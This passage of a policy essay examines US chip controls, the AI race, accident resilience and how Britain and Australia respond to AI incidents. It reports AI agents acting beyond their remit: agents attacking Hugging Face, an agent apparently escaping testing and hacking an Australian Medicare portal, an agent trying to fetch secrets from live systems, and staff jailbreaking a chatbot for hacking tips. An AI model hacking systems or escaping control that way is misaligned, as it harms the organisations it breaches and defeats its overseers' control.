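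If better algorithms halve the computing power needed every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a fivefold shortage should leave China about 19 months behind. Chinese developers trail by much less, so computing power evidently isn't the whole explanation. They can read published research, copy the answers of American models and concentrate their chips on a few projects. The controls may also have pushed them to find more efficient methods, which would offset some of the delay.

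A few months is still useful if defenders are already at work. The controls may also affect how much AI China can use more than how good its best model is, and a comparison of the best models would not show that effect. An army, ministry or criminal group that wants to run thousands of agents at once needs enough chips to run them all, and distillation doesn't supply chips.

### The race objection and Anthropic's policy change

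The main objection to pursuing a lead is that it speeds up the race and makes a pause less likely. If Washington believes every delay helps Beijing, safety measures that take time become hard to defend. Trump gave roughly this reason when he postponed his order on testing new models in May. Beijing has reason to see chip controls as an attempt to keep it behind permanently, and to build faster in response. Mast's amendment illustrates the American attitude. It would require an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" covering six topics, which include how to win the race and what would follow if China won it, but not accidents or the safety of American systems.

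In February 2026, Anthropic made pausing depend on having a significant lead, which shows how competition can weaken a safety commitment. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose the ability to do useful safety research. It also said that government action had been slow and that no company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone.

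These are serious reasons, but a rule like this works badly if every company adopts it. Companies are most tempted to cut corners when the race is close, but then none has a significant lead, so none pauses.

Supporters of leadership can cite the same policy in their favor, since it makes a lead the condition for pausing. Fist and colleagues make a similar argument when they recommend extending the American lead to gain time. If the United States is seven months ahead and wants to stay at least four months ahead, it can pause for three months. With no lead, it couldn't pause without falling behind. It would have to rebuild the lead before pausing again, so this approach could allow a round of safety work but not an indefinite halt.

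Export controls do not put Anthropic ahead of its closest competitors, OpenAI and Google, which are American and can buy the same chips. The United States could use a seven-month lead to pause only if its leading AI companies all slowed down together, which would take a law or an agreement that the government permits. This is why Amodei wants both chip controls and limits on the pace of American development. Koonin supports the lead but condemns rules that slow only Western developers, so under his programme the country could never use its lead to pause.

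A lead isn't always necessary for a short pause. In August, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks despite close competition. The example is discouraging, though, because the pause came after an accident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Why accidents matter to the competition

Jackson gives governments a more self-interested reason to care about such accidents. His paper for RAND draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious failures are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and affect one another quickly. Operators can make these accidents rarer, but they should expect some and prepare to recover. Jackson thinks AI will cause them regularly. He therefore compares competition in AI to a marathon, decided by what each country retains after the losses from these accidents.

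Small differences in growth can add up over decades. Suppose AI would make one country's economy grow by 10% a year, but accidents and misuse reduce that by four percentage points. A second country adopts AI more slowly and would grow by 9%, but it loses only two points. If the two economies start at the same size, the second is about 21% larger after 20 years of growth at 7% rather than 6%. These growth rates are invented and much too high for a rich country, but the slower adopter comes out ahead as long as the losses it avoids from accidents and misuse exceed the growth it gives up.

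Recent events suggest that accidents can delay a leader as well as cost it money. OpenAI's two-week pause used up about a twelfth of a six-month lead in the affected work, although the company could continue other projects. A worse accident might lead to a suspension lasting months, which could erase everything gained from the chip controls. A government that cares about leadership therefore has reason to pay for secure testing and quick recovery as well as customs inspections. Jackson recommends preparations by firms, infrastructure operators, individuals and every level of government. Most of these would also work against accidents with foreign models.

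His argument depends on the race being long. If the first country to automate AI research gained a decisive and permanent advantage, it could accept heavy losses and still win, and a rival with better hospitals and power grids would not catch up. The argument also works less well for accidents that cross borders. A worm released by a careless American agent could shut down Chinese factories as easily as American ones. Careful preparation at home would limit the damage without penalizing the careless country.

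## The United Kingdom and Australia as countries dependent on foreign AI

AI accidents can also harm countries that build little of the technology. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Australia has no frontier developer of its own to supervise. Britain is in almost the same position. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American, and Britain mostly relies on American and Chinese models.

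Both governments can secure their own systems and regulate organisations in their territory, but they depend on foreign companies, and sometimes on the US government, for early knowledge of the most advanced models.

### The Medicare portal breach

The website was a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent got in a few weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but the public didn't know until Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed it in late September. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls the breach one of the first known cases of a rogue AI agent hacking a public agency. TechRadar reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

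The damage seems to have been small. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reports a speech in which Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the Australian government knows of no access to personal medical records and has no evidence of a wider compromise. This is more reassuring if the portal kept good records of what its visitors did.

About three months passed between the break-in and Albanese's announcement. Reporting deadlines start only once someone notices an intrusion, and Neal Swaelens, who runs Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that mandatory reporting will have little impact unless someone also monitors agents as they run.

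| Measure | Could it have helped? | Who could have ensured it |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning the portal with a frontier model | Yes, if the agent used a flaw that the scan would have found | Australia |
| Alerts for unusual access | Yes, by revealing the intrusion in June | Australia |
| Keeping sensitive files on separate systems | Yes, by limiting what any intruder could reach | Australia |
| A duty on the portal's operator to report breaches | Only once the operator knew about the breach | Australia |
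| A duty on the developer to tell its victims | Yes, once OpenAI knew | A government with power over OpenAI |
| Approval before a model's release | Probably not, because the agent seems to have escaped during testing | A government with power over OpenAI |

The first three measures are ordinary security work that would also stop some human intruders, and Australia could have done them without OpenAI's help. Prompt notice is harder to get. Australia could make it a condition of selling AI services in the country, much as the EU's Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Otherwise it must rely on what other governments require. President Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). But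 a report to the US government would help an Australian agency only if someone passed it on.

### Britain's measures of 12 October

In his speech on 12 October, Narayan said a breach of Britain's defences was "likely, if not inevitable". He and two other ministers will lead an effort to use frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems before attackers do. The National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the ministry responsible for cyber security will work out how to contain incidents involving AI agents. The government will also examine how to identify and report near misses, according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*.

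Accounts of the scanning's results so far differ. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes Narayan as saying that frontier AI helped to "identify and address" more than a thousand vulnerabilities in two pilots. The news agency WAM (2026) calls them potential vulnerabilities, and NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* says only that the pilots identified them. If most were real and officials fixed them, the government did far better than the open-source maintainers who had patched 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported. That is plausible, because a department can order its own staff to fix a flaw.

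Narayan also said that the government's vulnerability-monitoring service had helped cut the time taken to fix identified weaknesses from 50 days to eight. He presented the new AI work as building on that service, so the fall is not evidence of what frontier AI can do. It is also unclear whether the figure is a mean or a median, and whether it covers every kind of weakness or only those that are easy to fix. Suppose officials fix 90 of 100 weaknesses in two days each and the other ten in 62 days. The mean is eight days, but attackers have two months to exploit any of those ten. The count also starts when the service identifies a weakness, which may have existed for years by then.

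A fall of that size would still be valuable on almost any definition. But eight days is longer than the three days US federal agencies had in October to deal with four flaws that the US cyber agency had listed as exploited.

In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objects that the announcement included "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She adds that a duty to report incidents might apply only to the victims. Narayan told companies not to release systems they can't control, but he had no power to make them comply. Polo is right about the developers, but her objection matters less for the scanning programme, which the government can expand without a new law.

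### What the cyber bill would add

A week later, on 19 October, the government went slightly further and tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow.

The bill updates Britain's 2018 security rules for essential services. Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025) explains that it would extend them to larger data centres, IT service providers and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. These organisations would have to give notice of a significant incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it and send a report within 72 hours. Serious breaches of the rules would bring fines linked to turnover. The rules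 would still not apply to much of the economy. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Birt objected to the bill covering only 12 infrastructure sectors, and that the government rejected his proposal for a single cyber regulator that could recommend adding more.

Commentators disagree about how far the new clause on AI would reach. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. On her reading, if an energy company used a foreign model, the developer could count as a critical supplier. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a narrower power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would capture,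 the minister said he might have to write to her. If ministers can't yet give an example, what the clause does will depend largely on the secondary legislation.

Miller mainly objects that reporting near misses would be voluntary at best. At his company, HelmGuard, an AI agent tried to fetch secrets from live systems, but the company's defences stopped it. Nothing was lost, so the bill wouldn't require the company to tell anyone, although other firms using similar agents would benefit from the warning. Compulsory reporting could backfire if it gave companies a reason not to look for such events. Aviation authorities reduce this problem by letting pilots report mistakes in confidence, and Britain could do the same for AI.

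By late November the bill had returned to MPs with the provisions on agents that the Lords had added, and it still needed royal assent.

Even the broad version would give Britain limited power over a developer in California. The government could threaten to keep the company's products out of the country, but British defenders need those products too. Smith gives the example of a flaw found with OpenAI's tools in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. She also cites research showing that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. She blames regulatory friction, but Britain has no general AI law, so part of the 7% probably has other causes, such as privacy law or companies' choice of where to launch first.

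In September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security. Like any national ban, such restrictions could keep British firms from using a dangerous model but couldn't stop someone abroad from using it against them. Similarly, the kill switches that some security companies want would let a hospital shut down its own AI agents, but not one attacking it from a foreign server.

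### Expertise without legal power

AISI gives Britain more influence than British law does. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that AISI has about 100 staff and £360 million in government funding, far more money than its American counterpart receives. AISI says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Its staff recently took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Companies have an interest in cooperating because AISI tells them what it finds, so they can fix the gaps before criminals find them.

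However, AISI has no legal right to see a model before release, and its access changed several times in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Access to American models |
|---|---|
| April | AISI is the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for testing |
| 12 June | Washington orders Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models; one returns on 1 July |
| Early September | AISI tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, but Anthropic gives Mythos 5.1 to nobody outside the United States |
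| Late September | Washington asks OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials have reviewed them |
| 12 October | Narayan announces that AISI has regained early access and is testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon |

Business Standard, carrying a Bloomberg report, describes the September measure as a request, which a British official confirmed, though it is often called a ban or a block. A senior American official defended it by saying "they're American companies", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Whether it was a request or a ban made little difference to AISI, because it had no legal claim to the models.

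Losing access to closed models would delay what Britain learns about AI capabilities more than reduce it. AISI can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, and it has found that the best ones are four to seven months behind the frontier on cyberattacks. If it could test only those, it might learn about a dangerous skill at about the same time as criminals do. American test results and the companies' own reports would fill some of the gap, but the companies would then be the main judges of their own models.

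Access was restored after weeks of lobbying, including talks at the United Nations and a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland, but it may not last. When Bloomberg asked Narayan whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", NDTV Profit reports.

Lord Tarassenko proposed amendments to the cyber bill that would give AISI statutory powers. A right to test any model before its sale in Britain would make AISI less dependent on goodwill. But a British law can't make an American company disobey an order from Washington, and the company could respond to the law by delaying its British launch. Testing also achieves little if nobody can act on the results. In a Commons exchange recorded by Westminster Brief, the MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that AISI's pre-release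 work had not prevented Musk's chatbot Grok from producing over three million sexualised images.

### Keeping services running without a foreign model

A dependent country also has to plan for losing a model that its hospitals and banks use every day. Speaking for the British government, which doesn't aim for self-sufficiency, Kendall defines AI sovereignty in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* as reducing excessive dependence in areas of national priority.

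Finance has the most developed rules for withstanding disruption. British regulators require financial firms to identify their important services, decide how much disruption each can tolerate, and show that they can stay within that limit. The Treasury can also designate outside suppliers whose failure would threaten the financial system. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that many firms check whether an AI system is accurate and fair but never ask what they would do without it. He wants them to rank each AI system by importance and difficulty of replacement, and to rehearse a fallback.

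Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for nineteen days during the June suspension. A bank that used it to monitor payments and could tolerate only one day without monitoring would have needed another model, or enough trained staff, ready in advance. A second American model would have been enough in June, but not if the US government had restricted every American developer. No foreign government can switch off an open-weight model running on the bank's own computers, though such a model might do the job less well.

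Shelby also warns of failures that outage monitors would not detect. If a supplier changes a model or a bank's customers change, the system may keep answering on time while its answers get worse. Firms therefore have to check the quality of the answers as well as uptime. Regulators can require all of this without any authority over the developer, because the duty falls on the bank.

### How to measure resilience

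Governments that spend money on resilience need a way to tell whether it is working. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting indicators of three things for each type of risk, and tries the method on Australia.

| What the framework assesses | Meaning | Some of the Australian cyber data |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that make a society more likely to suffer harm | 97.1% internet penetration; cyberattacks on 30.5% of businesses with ten or more staff, against an OECD average of about 19.5% |
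| Coping capacity | Resources for responding and recovering straight after a shock | A national cyber response centre open at all hours; 1.8 million software developers on the site GitHub |
| Adaptive capacity | Policies that reduce the risk over the medium and long term | Only 15% of government entities met required cyber security practices in 2024 |

The 15% figure was evidence of weak government security before the Medicare breach, though it isn't enough to tell whether the portal's operator was among the agencies that fell short. Yet an international index placed Australia in its top tier for cyber security at the time. Agencies may not follow even an excellent national strategy, so a government trying to foresee a breach should give more weight to what its agencies do than to its strategies.

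Some of the data are weak. Gandhi and colleagues use the number of GitHub developers as a rough substitute for the number of security professionals, but most programmers are not security specialists. One entry on chemical and biological preparedness appears to be a grade of B-minus from the chatbot Claude. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline for judging whether Australia's results were good enough, and they don't combine the results into a total score. That seems wise, because an average would hide a single weak agency, and an intruder needs only one.

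The framework also omits loss of control over AI because there are no good definitions yet for assessing a society's readiness for it. The Medicare breach was a case of loss of control, as nobody is known to have told the agent to attack. The cyber indicators are still useful because the same defences can stop a criminal or an AI agent acting without instructions to attack.

Measuring performance would add a lot. Britain's eight-day figure could indicate coping capacity well if the government also published the median time, the time taken for the slowest tenth of fixes and the number of weaknesses still unfixed, with separate figures for serious ones. Governments could also hire testers to attack their websites with an open-weight model and record how long staff take to notice. The results would show whether an agency could detect an intrusion in hours instead of months, which can't be learned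 by counting programmers or strategies.

### Countries that cannot build resilience at the same pace

Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could use such assessments to set stronger safeguards where a country is poorly prepared. Developers can do this for a model that runs on their own servers, but an open-weight model reaches every country on the same day, including those whose hospitals have no security staff. Good defences in America or Britain therefore don't show that releasing it is safe for everyone else.

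Poorer countries can't simply adopt the same defences, because many of these defences depend on things that take decades to build. A power company needs engineers to restore the grid after an attack, and a vaccination campaign needs clinics, transport and public trust. Bernardi and colleagues accept that adaptation requires technical, financial and institutional capacity. Money alone isn't enough, as Australia's 15% shows.

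Suppose a capability spreads seven months after it appears, and defenders everywhere start work as soon as it appears. By the exposure formula, a country that needs six months to prepare has no exposure, while one that needs three years is exposed for 29 months. Unequal resilience is therefore a good reason for caution about irreversible releases, but a short delay helps a country that needs years to prepare as little as it helps a hospital with very old software.

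Poor countries differ in how exposed they are. One with few digital services has fewer systems to attack, and India can build defences that the Democratic Republic of Congo can't. But poorer countries may hold back from useful technology because they can't protect it. If criminals repeatedly use AI tools to rob a new digital bank, its customers may go back to cash, or the government may buy a protected system from abroad and become dependent on the supplier.

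Richer countries can help most with defences that are easy to copy, such as software patches, screening tools for DNA orders and warnings about what has gone wrong elsewhere. But with its October amendment, the British government wants to restrict international information sharing under the bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, according to Telecompaper. Although there are good reasons to keep the details of an unfixed flaw from hostile states, once a patch exists, a hospital in Kenya needs the warning as much as a British hospital that runs the same software.
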